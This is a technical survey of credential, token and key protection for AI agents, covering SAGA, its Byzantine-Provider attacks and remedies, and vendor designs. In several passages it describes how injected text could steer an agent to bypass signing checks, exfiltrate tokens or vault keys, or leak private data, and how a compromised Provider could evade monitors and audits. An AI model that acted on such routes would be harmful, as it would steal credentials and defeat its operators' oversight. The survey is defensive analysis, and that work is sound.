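They recommend the design for infrequent, valuable signatures, such as those on code and documents, and explicitly exclude services that sign a token for every request. An orchestrator that authorizes a few releases a day could use it, but one that issues tokens continually would need faster hardware and would have to omit the judge.

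### Nobody tested human approval

No person reviewed a request in any of these experiments. In the attack trials, the software waited for an answer and treated the lack of one as a refusal. In the harmless inbox task, it approved the request automatically. The trials show that the kernel can send a request to a person and wait, but not that the person would make the right decision.

People who receive many requests tend to start approving them without looking, a problem known as approval fatigue. The prototype doesn't limit how many requests it sends, so an attacker could flood the operator and hide a bad request among good ones. The judge would help only against attackers who choose implausible file names. For jobs without an approved hash, the design is not much better than a hardware key with a rule that a person must approve every signature.

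The quality of each decision also depends on what the person sees. Someone who sees only `contract_v2_final_approved.txt` and a file size has no more information than the judge had. To approve an agent's own bug fix sensibly, the person would have to read the code, and a company that uses agents to save programmers' time may not want that. By default, OpenClaw lets the agent run commands on its host without approval, which its *Security trust model* describes as a deliberate choice about the user's experience.

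An attacker may also be able to turn approval off. MITRE found that the one-click attack on OpenClaw let an intruder reconfigure the agent so that it no longer asked the user for approval. In Sambrook and Sovio's design, the operator sets the approval rule when the kernel starts, and the agent has no tool for changing it. That should stop injected text from changing the rule, but an attacker who controls the operating system could alter the kernel or its settings.

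### The operating system and other routes to the key

The researchers' threat model excludes attackers who control the operating system. Against such an attacker, the emulator offers little protection even for the key itself, because it is an ordinary program whose memory the operating system can read. A physical chip would still protect the key, but the kernel that checks the hashes is a Python program on the host, so the attacker could skip it and send requests directly to the chip. Sambrook and Sovio argue that the attack results would be the same with a TPM. This is reasonable for text-only attacks, because the hash check runs before the request reaches the hardware. The trials do not show how either version would withstand an attacker who controls the machine.

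The kernel's log is also an ordinary file without protection against tampering, so after such an attack, investigators might not be able to trust its record of what the key had signed.

A company could also disable the protection by accident, without any attack on the operating system. PKCS#11 works with common programming tools, and one line in the OpenSSH settings lets Git sign commits with a key in the chip. This is convenient for programmers, but Git then reaches the chip without going through the kernel. An agent that can run commands on a machine where that key is available can run `git commit` and get a signature with no hash check, judge or human approval.

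Sambrook and Sovio therefore say that people and agents must never share a key. Separate keys are not enough if the programmer's key can still be used from the agent's machine, because injected text could lead the agent to sign as the programmer, who may have more authority than the agent. The researchers also advise keeping the OpenSSH setting off any machine the agent can reach. This rules out the common arrangement in which a coding agent runs on its user's laptop and shares the user's tools.

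## SAGA: tokens between agents, and what happens when the central authority is compromised

Many people will go on running agents on laptops that have no protected key store. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this situation that needs no special hardware. Each agent holds its own private keys, so an attacker who takes over an agent can act as that agent. The system limits which other agents the attacker can contact, how many requests the attacker can make and how long each permission lasts.

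A central service called the Provider enforces most of these limits. It keeps the list of users and agents, much like AgentKernel's registry, and also decides which agents may contact each other. *NostrAgent* (2026) calls SAGA the strongest centralized design but notes that the Provider is its only root of trust. Two of SAGA's designers and a colleague have since studied how much damage an attacker could do by controlling the Provider.

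### Registering a person and an agent

Suppose Alice runs the orchestrator from the running example and Bob runs the deployment agent. Each first registers as a user, with an email address, a password and a certificate from an outside certificate authority. The Provider uses an identity service to confirm that each applicant is a real person. Only users can register agents, so an agent cannot enrol copies of itself.

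Bob then generates the deployment agent's keys and sends the public halves to the Provider. The private keys in the system are as follows.

| Private key | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's signing key | Bob | Signs the agent's network address and public keys |
| Connection key | The deployment agent | Identifies the agent when it opens an encrypted connection |
| Access control key | The deployment agent | Helps to create a shared secret when this agent contacts another |
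| One-time keys | The deployment agent | Each helps to create one shared secret when another agent contacts this one |
| Provider's signing key | The Provider | Signs each agent's registration record |
| Authority's signing key | The certificate authority | Signs certificates for users, agents and the Provider |

Someone who copies the Provider's database therefore does not get any agent's private keys. But Syros and colleagues ran their tests with the certificate authority inside the Provider. An attacker with full control of that Provider could issue certificates in anyone's name and pose as any agent, so a real deployment would have to run the certificate authority separately.

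An attacker who controls the deployment agent's process can copy its keys and use them on another computer. Bob's own signing key and password are safer only if he keeps them where the agent can't read them, which takes some care on a shared laptop. If the agent can read them, the attacker could probably register new agents in Bob's name. Syros and colleagues assume this does not happen.

### The contact policy

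Bob also gives the Provider a contact policy, which is a list of rules about who may contact the deployment agent. Each rule has a pattern for agents' names and a budget of one-time keys. Syros and colleagues give this example:

| Agents that match | Budget |
|---|---|
| `alice@company.com:calendar_agent` | 15 |
| `*@company.com:calendar_agent` | 10 |
| `*@company.com:*` | 25 |
| `bob@mail.com:*` | 100 |

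Alice's calendar agent matches the top three rules. The Provider applies the most specific one, so that agent can obtain 15 keys. An agent that matches no rule gets none, and Bob can block an agent by giving it a budget of −1.

The Provider keeps a separate count for each pair of agents, which weakens rules with wildcards. Under the third rule, an employee who registers ten agents seems to get a budget of 25 keys for each of them. Unique identities make the ten agents traceable to one employee, but they don't stop the employee from using all ten budgets. Syros and colleagues nevertheless say that unique identities prevent Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many participants.

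### From a one-time key to a token

When the orchestrator first wants to contact the deployment agent, the two follow these steps:

1. The orchestrator asks the Provider for access. The Provider checks Bob's policy, returns the deployment agent's address and one public one-time key, and reduces the orchestrator's remaining budget by one.
2. The orchestrator checks Bob's signatures on the address and the key. It then opens an encrypted connection to the deployment agent, and each agent checks the other's certificate.
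3. The orchestrator sends the one-time key and its own registration record, which the Provider signed earlier. The deployment agent checks the signature.
4. Both agents compute the same secret without sending it.
5. The deployment agent uses the secret to encrypt an access control token, keeps a copy and sends the token to the orchestrator.
6. The orchestrator attaches the token to every request. The deployment agent checks that the token belongs to the orchestrator, has not expired and has requests left.

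Step 4 uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Everyone knows a large prime number `p` and a base `g`. The deployment agent has a secret number `a` for this one-time key and has published `g^a mod p`. The orchestrator's access control key is a secret number `b`, and it has published `g^b mod p`. Each side raises the other's public number to its own secret power:

`(g^b)^a mod p = (g^a)^b mod p`

With the toy values `p = 23`, `g = 5`, `a = 7` and `b = 3`, the public numbers are 17 and 10. The deployment agent computes `10^7 mod 23 = 14`, and the orchestrator computes `17^3 mod 23 = 14`. With numbers as large as those used in practice, nobody knows a practical way to get the secret from the two public numbers. The prototype uses an equivalent calculation on an elliptic curve.

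Both agents convert the result into an encryption key `K`, and the deployment agent creates

`token = Enc_K(random number, time issued, expiry, maximum requests, orchestrator's public access control key)`

The last field makes a copy of the token useless by itself. If another agent presents it over its own connection, the deployment agent finds that the names don't match and closes the connection.

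Under this scheme no central key signs tokens. Each agent makes the tokens that it will later check, so a thief who steals one agent's keys cannot forge tokens for every service, unlike the thief who stole Microsoft's key. However, the orchestrator also knows `K` and could encrypt a token with a higher request limit, so the deployment agent has to compare each token with its stored copy, as in the stateful validation that the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended.

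### How much a compromised orchestrator can do

Suppose Bob uploads 12 one-time keys and gives the orchestrator a budget of five. The deployment agent's tokens last ten minutes and allow 20 requests. At 14:00 an attacker takes over the orchestrator, which has already used two of its five keys. The orchestrator's current token expires at 14:04 and has 12 requests left.

The attacker can use those 12 requests and then obtain three more tokens:

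`12 + 3 × 20 = 72 requests`

After that, the Provider issues no more keys until Bob raises the budget. The tokens are valid for at most `4 + 3 × 10 = 34` minutes in total, but those minutes need not be consecutive. In the published design, an unused budget does not expire, so the attacker could save the last key for the following week.

Now suppose the attacker obtains a fresh token at 14:04 and Bob blocks the orchestrator at 14:10. The Provider gives out no more keys, but the attacker may be able to use the existing token until 14:14. Syros and colleagues say at one point that removing an agent from the contact list also ends its token, but the checks they list for the deployment agent cover only the token's owner, expiry and request count. To be safe, Bob should also have the deployment agent delete its copy of the token.

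The limits apply separately to each agent that the orchestrator may contact. If ten agents had the same policy as Bob's, the attacker could send each of them up to 100 requests. The attacker could also use up keys that other agents need. If Bob's policy gave a testing agent a budget of ten, an attacker who controlled that agent could take most of Bob's 12 keys and leave other agents unable to reach the deployment agent.

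A more serious problem is that the attacker may need only one request. Syros and colleagues describe a token as limited to a specific task, but none of its fields specifies a task. Instead, the two agents discard the token when they consider the task finished. If the deployment agent does whatever the orchestrator asks, the attacker can install hotfix 4.3 with the first of the 72 requests. A signed token with a scope of "install billing 4.2 on test" would prevent this, so Bob would need a check of that kind as well.

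### The security analysis and the tests

Syros and colleagues tested eight kinds of malicious agent. Seven failed, including agents without a valid certificate, agents with an expired token or another agent's token, agents outside the contact policy, and an agent that tried to register copies of itself. The eighth had a valid token, and the system accepted its requests until the token ran out.

In conference slides on *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) count all eight attacks as mitigated, which is fair only if "mitigated" includes limiting the damage. They also list defending against prompt injection as a non-goal, although injected text is one of the easiest ways to take over an agent that has a valid token.

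The group also used ProVerif and Verifpal, two programs that analyse models of security protocols, to prove that messages between agents stay secret and that agents are who they appear to be. The proofs assume an attacker who can intercept any message and make up new ones, but cannot break the underlying cryptography. They are an advantage over InterSAGE, whose signature exchange seems to allow impersonation. However, they cover attacks by outsiders on the network, not by a malicious agent that follows the protocol.

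The cryptography is cheap. Registering an agent takes the Provider about 213 milliseconds, and the calculations for a new token take about 7. The main cost is the trip to the Provider, which an agent makes only when it needs another token. For `m` requests, the total cost is

`(round trip to the Provider + 7 ms) × (m / requests per token, rounded up)`

If the round trip takes 150 milliseconds, the average time per request over 100 requests is about 157 milliseconds with single-use tokens and about 8 milliseconds when each token covers 20 requests.

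Syros and colleagues also had pairs of agents schedule a meeting, prepare an expense report and write a blog post. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each job. The expense report was the quickest, at about 28 seconds, so the delay never exceeded 0.6% of a job's running time.

The 2026 slides give a capacity of about 270 million agents for a larger version of the Provider. This figure seems to be based on each agent needing one token a day, or roughly 190,000 requests a minute in total. With one-minute tokens, the same system would presumably serve about 190,000 agents. Shorter token lifetimes give attackers less time but require a much more powerful Provider.

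### What a malicious Provider can do

All these results depend on a Provider that follows the rules. Syros and colleagues allowed for a Provider that might snoop on its users' data and traffic, but not for one that gave false answers. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes SAGA as strong within a single organisation, but argues that agents from different organisations may have no central party they all trust.

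In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) drop the assumption that the Provider is honest. A "Byzantine" component may do anything, including give false information, whereas a merely faulty one stops working. They divide the Provider into a part that handles messages, a part that decides who may contact whom, and a database. They carry out 16 attacks on their own replicated version of SAGA, each from one of these parts.

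| What the attacker does | Example | Attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps people out of the system | Change a new user's password before storing it | 2 |
| Breaks the link between an agent and a person | Skip the identity check | 1 |
| Takes private data | Copy email addresses and passwords | 2 |
| Stops users from managing their agents | Discard a request to revoke an agent | 2 |
| Allows forbidden contact | Approve an agent that the policy excludes | 4 |
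| Blocks permitted contact | Delete an agent's one-time keys | 5 |

Some of this damage is hard to reverse. Each person can have only one account, so a corrupted registration could keep someone locked out even after the operator repairs the Provider. Stolen passwords may also work on other websites.

### Contact without permission

Suppose Bob's policy does not allow Mallory's registered agent to contact the deployment agent. The compromised Provider approves the contact anyway and gives Mallory's agent a one-time key. The deployment agent receives a valid key and a valid registration record, so it issues a genuine token that gives Mallory access Bob meant to deny.

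The attacker can produce this result from any part of the Provider. They can make the decision component approve the request, make the message handler bypass a refusal, or make the database return a false version of Bob's policy. Bob signs his agent's address and keys, but in the published protocol his signature does not cover the policy, so checking signatures would not reveal the change.

A compromised Provider can also give Mallory all the deployment agent's one-time keys at once. Mallory can then start new sessions without contacting the Provider, even after the operator has repaired it. With all 12 keys from the earlier example, Mallory could make 240 requests. These are only the public halves of the keys, but they work rather like bearer tokens when the deployment agent treats them as proof of permission.

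The fixed supply of one-time keys does at least limit how many tokens the deployment agent can create, and the Provider cannot raise that limit. The agent needs the private half of a one-time key to create each token, and only Bob can give it more keys. This assumes that the agent never accepts the same one-time key twice.

Bob could also give the deployment agent its own copy of the policy and have it refuse anyone not on the list. Laws and colleagues warn that an attacker with a leaked key might try again under a different identity. Still, a local check would prevent the simplest version of the attack, in which Mallory uses her agent's own name.

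An attacker can get private data from an agent with very little contact. In one of the SAGA paper's transcripts, Mallory's agent asked Bob's agent for Bob's travel expenses, email address and bank account number, supposedly for a reimbursement. Bob's agent sent all of them in its first reply.

### False identities and blocked revocation

SAGA relies on the Provider's identity check to ensure that every agent belongs to a real person. A compromised Provider can skip the check and register an invented user. Other agents will accept that user's agents as properly registered, and if one of them causes harm, investigators will have no person to trace it to. To repair the damage, the operator would have to verify all users again or compare the whole registry with the identity service's records.

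The third attack Bob should worry about is blocked revocation. If he discovers that the orchestrator is compromised and asks the Provider to block it, a malicious Provider can discard the request and report success. In a second version, the database applies the change to a different agent. Either way, Bob thinks the orchestrator is blocked and has little reason to take further action.

In the earlier example, the attacker could still make only 72 requests if the Provider kept enforcing the orchestrator's budget. If the Provider ignored the budget too, the attacker could use all ten of Bob's remaining keys and make 212 requests in total. Bob might then notice that his supply of keys was low and upload more.

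The 16 attacks make the Provider misbehave without stealing its signing key, so keeping that key in an HSM would not prevent any of them. A thief with the key could sign registration records for agents that appear in no registry, though they would also need certificates and one-time keys. Like the tokens in the Microsoft breach, these records would leave no trace in the issuer's logs. The Provider signs only when someone registers an agent, so even a slow HSM could probably hold the key.

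### Four ways to protect the Provider

Laws and colleagues propose four remedies. The delays below show how much time each version of the Provider adds to a task when the Provider's parts and the agents are on different continents. Ordinary SAGA adds 0.32 seconds in the same test.

| Remedy | Effect on false answers from the Provider | Throughput compared with SAGA | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated agreement (SAGA-BFT) | Prevents them if few enough copies are compromised | About 1% | 2.45 s |
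| Monitoring (SAGA-MON) | Detects most of them soon afterwards | About 95% | 0.33–0.34 s |
| Client auditing (SAGA-AUD) | Detects some of them, depending on whom they affect | About 85% | 0.33–0.34 s |
| Hybrid (SAGA-HYB) | Prevents them for selected agents and detects them for others | Depends on the mix | 0.63 s on average |

None of these remedies stops a compromised Provider from leaking private data. They are designed to ensure correct answers, and a Provider can answer every request correctly while sending copies of the database to an attacker.

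### Replicated agreement

The ordinary replicated version of SAGA uses Raft, a method that keeps several copies of a system consistent when some fail. Raft needs `2f + 1` copies to tolerate `f` failures, so three copies can tolerate one. It assumes that a failed copy stops responding, so it offers little protection against a copy that sends false messages.

SAGA-BFT needs `3f + 1` copies to tolerate `f` compromised ones. With four copies, one can be compromised, and three must agree on every decision. Any two groups of three share at least two members, at least one of which is honest, so the system could reach two conflicting decisions only if an honest copy approved both. With three copies and groups of two, the only shared member might be the compromised copy, which could approve both decisions.

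If the assumptions hold, this prevents forbidden contact, false registrations and discarded revocations, because one compromised copy cannot make any of these decisions alone. But four copies running the same software may share a bug, and one administrator may have access to all of them. To get much benefit from replication, an operator would have to run the copies on separate systems with separate administrators.

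Leaks also weaken the protection against forbidden contact. Each copy of the database holds the one-time public keys, so a single compromised copy could send them to Mallory. The deployment agent would need further proof that the other copies had approved Mallory's request.

SAGA-BFT handles about 1% as many requests as SAGA for the most common operation. Its copies have to exchange many more messages, because the number of messages grows with the square of the number of copies, whereas in Raft it grows linearly. With only four copies, though, the extra messages seem unlikely to explain a hundredfold slowdown. Some of the slowdown probably comes from BigchainDB, the blockchain database used in the test, so a system built for this purpose might do better.

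However, the benchmarks replicated only the database. Nine of the 16 attacks came from the parts that handle messages and make decisions, and a full SAGA-BFT would have to replicate those too. Laws and colleagues argue that the database accounts for most of the overhead. This is plausible, but they have not shown that the complete system works.

An operator could compensate for low throughput by making tokens last longer, so that agents contact the Provider less often. With 1% of the throughput, ten-minute tokens would have to last nearly 17 hours to serve the same number of agents. Users would be protected against a compromised Provider, but a compromised agent would have much more time to misuse its tokens before they expired.

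### Monitoring

SAGA-MON leaves the Provider as it is and adds a separate program that checks its work. A trusted web server in front of the Provider records every request and reply, and the monitor reads the database's contents directly. It then checks that:

- every successful request caused the right change in the database
- every change in the database came from a real request
- every decision about contact followed the policy in force at the time

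If the Provider discards Bob's revocation but reports success, the monitor finds a successful request with no matching change. If the Provider gives Mallory a key, the monitor finds a decision that Bob's policy doesn't allow.

The monitor has to wait briefly before raising an alarm, because legitimate changes take time to reach the database. Laws and colleagues set the wait to 100 milliseconds, long enough to avoid nearly all false alarms between the east and west coasts of the United States. In a one-minute test, a malicious controller tampered with 30% of requests, and the monitor detected every attack shortly after it happened. The operator would then restart the compromised part from a clean copy, but Mallory would already have received her key and might have used it.

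The published checks do not seem to cover false identities. If the Provider skips the identity check but stores the new user's details correctly, the request and the database still match. To catch this, the monitor would also have to watch the Provider's messages to the identity service. Laws and colleagues left this attack out of their detection test.

Monitoring also shifts some trust to whoever runs the monitor. Laws and colleagues worry about insiders at cloud companies, but they expect the cloud operator to run it. An insider with access to both the Provider and the monitor could defeat the arrangement. The monitor also reads users' traffic unencrypted, including passwords, so private data could leak from it too.

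### Client auditing

Users who don't trust the operator can test the Provider themselves with SAGA-AUD. An auditor sends requests whose correct answers are known. For example, the auditor registers an agent, revokes it and tries to contact it. Other tests use two agents that should be able to communicate, two that should not, and a new user with invalid credentials. The last test could catch a Provider that skips identity checks.

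The time to detection depends on how often the Provider misbehaves. Suppose it attacks a share `α` of requests, each test notices an attack with probability `q`, and the auditor runs `m` tests every `δ` seconds. Then

`chance of detection in one round = 1 − (1 − αq)^m`

`expected time to detection = δ / (chance of detection in one round)`

With four perfect tests every 15 seconds, an auditor would take about 20 seconds on average to detect a Provider that attacks 30% of requests, and more than six minutes to detect one that attacks 1%. To have a 90% chance of staying hidden for one minute, a Provider could attack only about one request in 150.

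These numbers look good, but they depend on the attacker choosing requests at random. An attacker who only wants to reach Bob's deployment agent can treat everyone else honestly, including the auditor. Laws and colleagues stress that auditors must look like ordinary users, but that would not help here because the attacker only has to recognise Bob. Auditing therefore seems useful against widespread misbehaviour but weak against a targeted attack.

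In the benchmarks, audit requests made up a quarter of the load, and throughput fell to about 85%. An operator could lose less throughput by running fewer audits, but would then detect attacks more slowly.

### The hybrid

SAGA-HYB divides users and agents among several smaller Providers, called shards, and gives each shard the protection its agents need. A bank's payment agent might go on a shard with replicated agreement, and a calendar agent on one with monitoring. A router sends each request to the right shard. An attacker who compromises one shard can change only that shard's data.

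With one of ten shards on SAGA-BFT and the rest on SAGA-MON, the average delay is about 0.63 seconds, roughly twice that of ordinary SAGA. However, agents on the SAGA-BFT shard still wait about 2.5 seconds for a new token, and agents on the other shards get only the protection that monitoring provides. The 2.5-second wait may be acceptable for agents that need the stronger protection, because the language models in the same tests took between 8 and 34 seconds.

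Agents also contact each other across shards. The payment agent's shard can enforce that agent's contact policy, but it may have to rely on another shard to identify the caller. If an attacker registers an invented user on a weaker shard, and the payment agent's policy admits that user's agents, replicated agreement on the payment agent's shard will not keep them out.

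## Products that keep credentials outside the agent's process

SAGA leaves private keys with the agents, but several companies now offer systems meant to avoid this. 1Password has a design for agents on a personal computer. Keycard and Smallstep have a joint product that ties an agent's access to a particular machine. Anthropic's Managed Agents service runs agents in the cloud and adds their credentials at a point the agents cannot reach.

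These descriptions come from the products' makers, although two outside reviewers have examined Managed Agents. Managed Agents has been in public beta since April 2026, Keycard and Smallstep opened sign-ups for early access in March, and 1Password has released only part of its design.

### 1Password: a local application that holds the key

*Delegated authority, running locally* (Culea, 2026) describes how 1Password, a password manager company, would handle an agent on someone's laptop. A laptop does not normally attest to which program is making a request, and other programs under the same user account can read the agent's memory. The design therefore keeps the long-lived key in a separate application that the user already trusts and that acts as a broker between the agent and the authorization server.

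Suppose a coding assistant needs to open a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code:

1. At installation, the broker creates a key pair in the TPM on a Windows computer, or in the Secure Enclave, a protected processor in Apple devices. It registers the public key with the authorization server.
2. The developer logs in with a phishing-resistant method, such as a security key. The assistant receives a token that represents the developer's own authority.
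3. The assistant asks the broker for an identity token. The broker checks which program is asking, then signs a token that names the assistant and lasts at most ten minutes.
4. The assistant exchanges both tokens for an access token that names the developer and the assistant. This token permits only opening a pull request in one repository.
5. Before each action, the assistant sends the authorization server a hash of what it intends to do. It gets back a token for that action, valid for about a minute.
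6. The repository's server checks the access token and the action token.

Naming both parties fixes the problem Taos had when it shortened "workstation for Bob" to "Bob". That problem is still common. VentureBeat cites a survey of 228 IT and security professionals in which 68% could not distinguish agents' activity from people's in their logs.

Culea gives the example of a tool result that tells the assistant to delete a branch and push code to production. Culea argues that the server would reject these actions because nobody issued a token for them. But in the published sequence the assistant writes its own statement of intent, so a misled assistant could declare that it intends to delete the branch and request a token for that. The actual protection seems to come from the access token, which covers only pull requests. Culea concedes that the hash proves only what the assistant declared.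 Sambrook and Sovio's hash check is stronger because the operator approves the content before the agent reads anything.

### How the broker recognizes a program

Software publishers sign the programs they release, and macOS and Windows can check those signatures. When a process contacts the broker, the broker uses this check to identify the program's publisher. It then puts the publisher's name in the identity token, so malware cannot get a token just by calling itself a well-known assistant.

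The security chip protects the broker's key, but it plays no part in this check and has no information about which program asked the broker for a token. The authorization server trusts the broker, and the broker trusts the operating system, so an attacker who controls the operating system could probably deceive the broker, as with AgentKernel.

Like the hashes in Nexus, the signature does not show what the process has done since it started, so the broker may still accept an assistant after an attacker has injected code into it. If the agent is written as a script, the signed program may be a general interpreter such as Python, and a broker that accepts the interpreter would accept any script it runs.

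Culea calls the check a strong signal but not a hardware-rooted proof. There is better evidence of which machine registered the key if the company manages the laptop, so the authorization server grants personal laptops narrower permissions and requires their users to log in again more often.

The released product, 1Password for Claude, checks the signature of the connecting application, asks the user to approve each request and choose what to share, and does not give sensitive values to the agent. It does not yet have the token exchange or the tokens for individual actions, so much of the protection against misuse currently depends on the user's approval, which Sambrook and Sovio's experiment did not test.

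### Keycard and Smallstep: a certificate tied to one machine

Unlike 1Password's broker, which tries to identify the program, Smallstep identifies the machine. In its joint product with Keycard, Smallstep issues the machine a certificate only after attestation, and Keycard decides what the agent may do. Access requires the certificate (Keycard and Smallstep, 2026).

The certificate part uses the Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME), a protocol that lets web servers obtain certificates by proving control of a domain name. *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Device Attestation Extension* (Weeks, Mallaya and colleagues, 2026) adapts it so that a device can prove its identity instead. The extension was still an IETF draft in August 2026, but Smallstep has offered it since 2022.

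A TPM comes with an endorsement key, which the manufacturer certifies. As Slatman, in *Managed Device Attestation*, explains, the TPM's designers let this key decrypt but not sign, to make it harder to track devices. The TPM therefore needs a second key, called an attestation key, and a server has to confirm that it belongs to a genuine chip:

1. The device sends an attestation server the manufacturer's certificate and the public half of a new attestation key.
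2. The server checks the certificate and encrypts a random secret with the public endorsement key.
3. The TPM decrypts the secret, and the device sends it back.
4. The server compares the two secrets and issues a certificate for the attestation key.

An impostor with a copy of the manufacturer's certificate would fail at step 3, because it would not have the private endorsement key. The device can now order the certificate it will actually use:

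1. The device asks the ACME server for a certificate and gives an identifier, typically its serial number.
2. The server replies with a random token.
3. The device combines the token with a hash of the public key for its ACME account: `challenge = token ‖ hash(account key)`.
4. The TPM generates another key pair. The attestation key signs a statement that covers the new public key and the challenge.
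5. The device sends this statement to the server, which checks that it comes from a trusted source, contains the right challenge and matches the serial number.
6. The device sends a certificate request with the new public key. The server confirms that this is the key in the statement and issues a short-lived certificate.

Including the account key stops someone with a different account from using the statement. The certificate's private key never leaves the TPM, so the certificate is useless on another machine. On Apple devices, Apple's own servers do the first stage, so the ACME server has to trust Apple.

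A developer starts the agent with the command `keycard run`. In the joint process Smallstep describes, the user delegates a task, Keycard issues a token limited to that task, the agent proves which device it is on, and Smallstep issues the certificate. Keycard's chief executive, Livingstone, says in *Bringing Verified Device Identity to Agents with Smallstep* that Keycard then checks both the device and the agent's permissions at every tool call.

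Livingstone's main example is an agent that accidentally publishes a cloud password in a public code repository, where an attacker finds it. Device attestation is a good defence against this, because the attacker is on a different machine. It is much weaker against an attacker on the approved laptop, because the message sequence proves that the laptop is known but not that its software is sound. Slatman treats checking the firmware and operating system as a further step. Smallstep can refuse a certificate if the company's management software reports a problem, but malware that controls the operating system might be able to falsify the report.

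### Servers without a security chip

An engineer at West AI Labs, writing as moto-westai, objects that the Keycard system needs Apple's Secure Enclave or the equivalent chip in an Android device. This would exclude Linux, Windows and cloud servers, where most companies run their agents. West AI Labs is building a rival product that relies on software checks.

The claim about platforms seems to be wrong. Smallstep's *Finally, a real standard for device security* lists support for Windows and Linux computers with a TPM, and for virtual machines on VMware and on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Those virtual machines use a virtual TPM, software that does the chip's job and runs outside the virtual machine.

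A virtual TPM can keep the key from an attacker who controls the agent or the operating system inside the virtual machine. Smallstep says it also stops a copy of the virtual machine from passing as the original. But the customer has to trust the cloud company that runs the virtual TPM rather than a separate chip. Agents running in containers on one virtual machine would also normally share its virtual TPM, so the certificate would identify the machine but not which agent made a request.

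The objection is more convincing when applied to the work involved. Smallstep's customers need an up-to-date inventory of their devices, which a small company may not have. Employees' own devices enrol without hardware attestation. Support also varies between suppliers. For example, DigiCert's *ACME device attestation* covers only Apple devices.

Weeks and colleagues expect companies to have some devices that cannot attest. They allow a server to offer another kind of challenge alongside attestation, and a device needs to pass only one. This helps companies introduce the system gradually, but an attacker could also choose the easier challenge. To limit the damage, the server could give fewer permissions to devices that did not attest, as 1Password's design does for personal laptops.

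The engineer also argues that most agent failures come from missing rules, as when tool servers accept requests from anyone, and that software checks would have caught them. That may be true, but it is a weak argument against attestation, because Keycard also applies rules to each tool call, and a copied token passes the same permission rules as the original.

### Managed Agents: credentials added outside the sandbox

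Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that the company's service originally ran everything for an agent in one container. Code that Claude wrote ran beside the credentials, so an attacker only had to inject text that got Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new sessions without the original restrictions. Anthropic considered giving the agent narrower tokens, but did not want to rely on assumptions about what Claude could not do with them.

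Anthropic now runs the agent's code in a separate container, called a sandbox, and stores credentials in a vault outside it. The program that calls the model and passes on its tool requests also runs outside the sandbox. When Claude uses an MCP tool, such as one for Slack, the call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and uses it to contact Slack. Neither the sandbox nor the program that calls the model gets the credential.

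Many command-line tools instead expect a key in an environment variable. For these tools, Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes putting a meaningless placeholder string in the sandbox. The system replaces the placeholder with the real key when a request leaves for an approved address.

This works only if the tool sends the key unchanged. Amazon's cloud tools, for example, use a secret to calculate a signature for each request, so in the sandbox they would sign with the placeholder and produce an invalid signature. The system also replaces secrets only in outgoing requests. If a tool exchanges its key for a temporary token, that token arrives in the sandbox, where an attacker could copy it. Anthropic advises customers to make the exchange themselves and put the resulting token in the vault.

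An agent could also obtain the real key if the system replaces placeholders in the body of a request. For example, injected text could tell the agent to create a page in Notion, a note-taking service, with the placeholder as its text. The system would presumably write the real key onto the page, where the agent could read it. Anthropic recommends limiting replacement to request headers, where most services expect a key, but by default the system replaces placeholders in both the headers and the body.

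Git credentials are harder to assess. Anthropic uses a repository's access token to copy the code into the sandbox and "wires" the token into Git's settings so the agent can upload changes. In an ordinary Git installation, a program in the sandbox could read a token stored in those settings. But Anthropic says tokens are never reachable from the sandbox, so the settings may point to a proxy instead.

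Software and network controls, not a security chip, keep the credentials separate from the agent, so customers depend on Anthropic to operate the vault, proxy and sandbox correctly. Pluto Security tested the service from inside a sandbox in April 2026 and found no vault credentials there. It tried to connect directly to the internet and to reach the cloud provider's internal services, but could not get around the proxy.

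Pluto Security found that the agent could read ordinary environment variables, attached files and its system prompt, so the vault does not protect keys that customers put in those places. By default, the agent also had unrestricted internet access through the proxy and could use all eight built-in tools without approval.

Customers can also run the sandbox on their own infrastructure, as Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains. They then need either their own proxy to replace the placeholders or a hosting company, such as Vercel, that adds credentials at the network boundary.

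### What a stolen token is worth

The value of a copied token depends partly on whether the service requires proof of possession, such as the DPoP signatures that Fett and colleagues specify. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, describe an alternative in which the client presents a certificate when it opens an encrypted connection. It has to use the matching private key to complete the connection. The issuer puts a hash of the certificate in the token, and the verifier accepts the token only if

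`hash in token = SHA-256(certificate used for this connection)`

This alternative needs one client signature per connection, whereas DPoP needs one per request. The difference could matter with a slow security chip. The TPM in Sambrook and Sovio's experiment took 341 milliseconds per signature, so 100 requests over one connection would require about 34 seconds of signing with DPoP and about a third of a second with a certificate. But if a separate device, such as a load balancer, handles the encrypted connection, the verifier needs a trustworthy way to learn which certificate the client used.

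| System | Token an attacker might copy | What the copy is worth | Proof of possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password's full design | Access token | Up to about 15 minutes of the access it permits | Not part of the design |
| 1Password's full design | Token for one action | About a minute, for that action only | Not part of the design |
| Keycard and Smallstep | Access token | Nothing on another machine if the service checks the device's key, otherwise the permitted access until it expires | Only at services that support it |
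| Managed Agents | Session token | Use of the session's credentials, if the thief can reach the proxy | None described |

1Password's design relies on short token lifetimes. Its access token is a bearer token, though the repository's server also requires a separate token for each action. The developer's own token may be more valuable to an attacker than either, because it has wider permissions and the assistant receives it in step 2. Culea gives no lifetime for it. The design includes a gateway that keeps the access and action tokens away from the language model, but if the gateway shares the agent's process, an attacker who controls that process can read them. The broker has a key in hardware, so 1Password could add proof of possession by having the broker sign the agent's requests with that key.

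With Keycard, the agent signs each request with the device's key, but only for services that Keycard's customers have built with its tools or that already support proof of possession. At other services, a thief can use a stolen token from any machine until it expires. Even when a service checks the key, malware on the approved device may be able to get signatures from the chip.

In Managed Agents, the vault may hold long-lived bearer tokens, but an attacker in the sandbox cannot copy them. VentureBeat concludes that a compromised sandbox contains nothing an attacker can reuse. For the session token, this is true only if the proxy refuses requests from outside the sandbox, and Anthropic does not describe how the proxy does this. An attacker who still controls the agent can send requests through the proxy without copying anything. If a Slack credential allows both reading and posting, the vault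 cannot limit it to reading, but the customer can block the posting tool.

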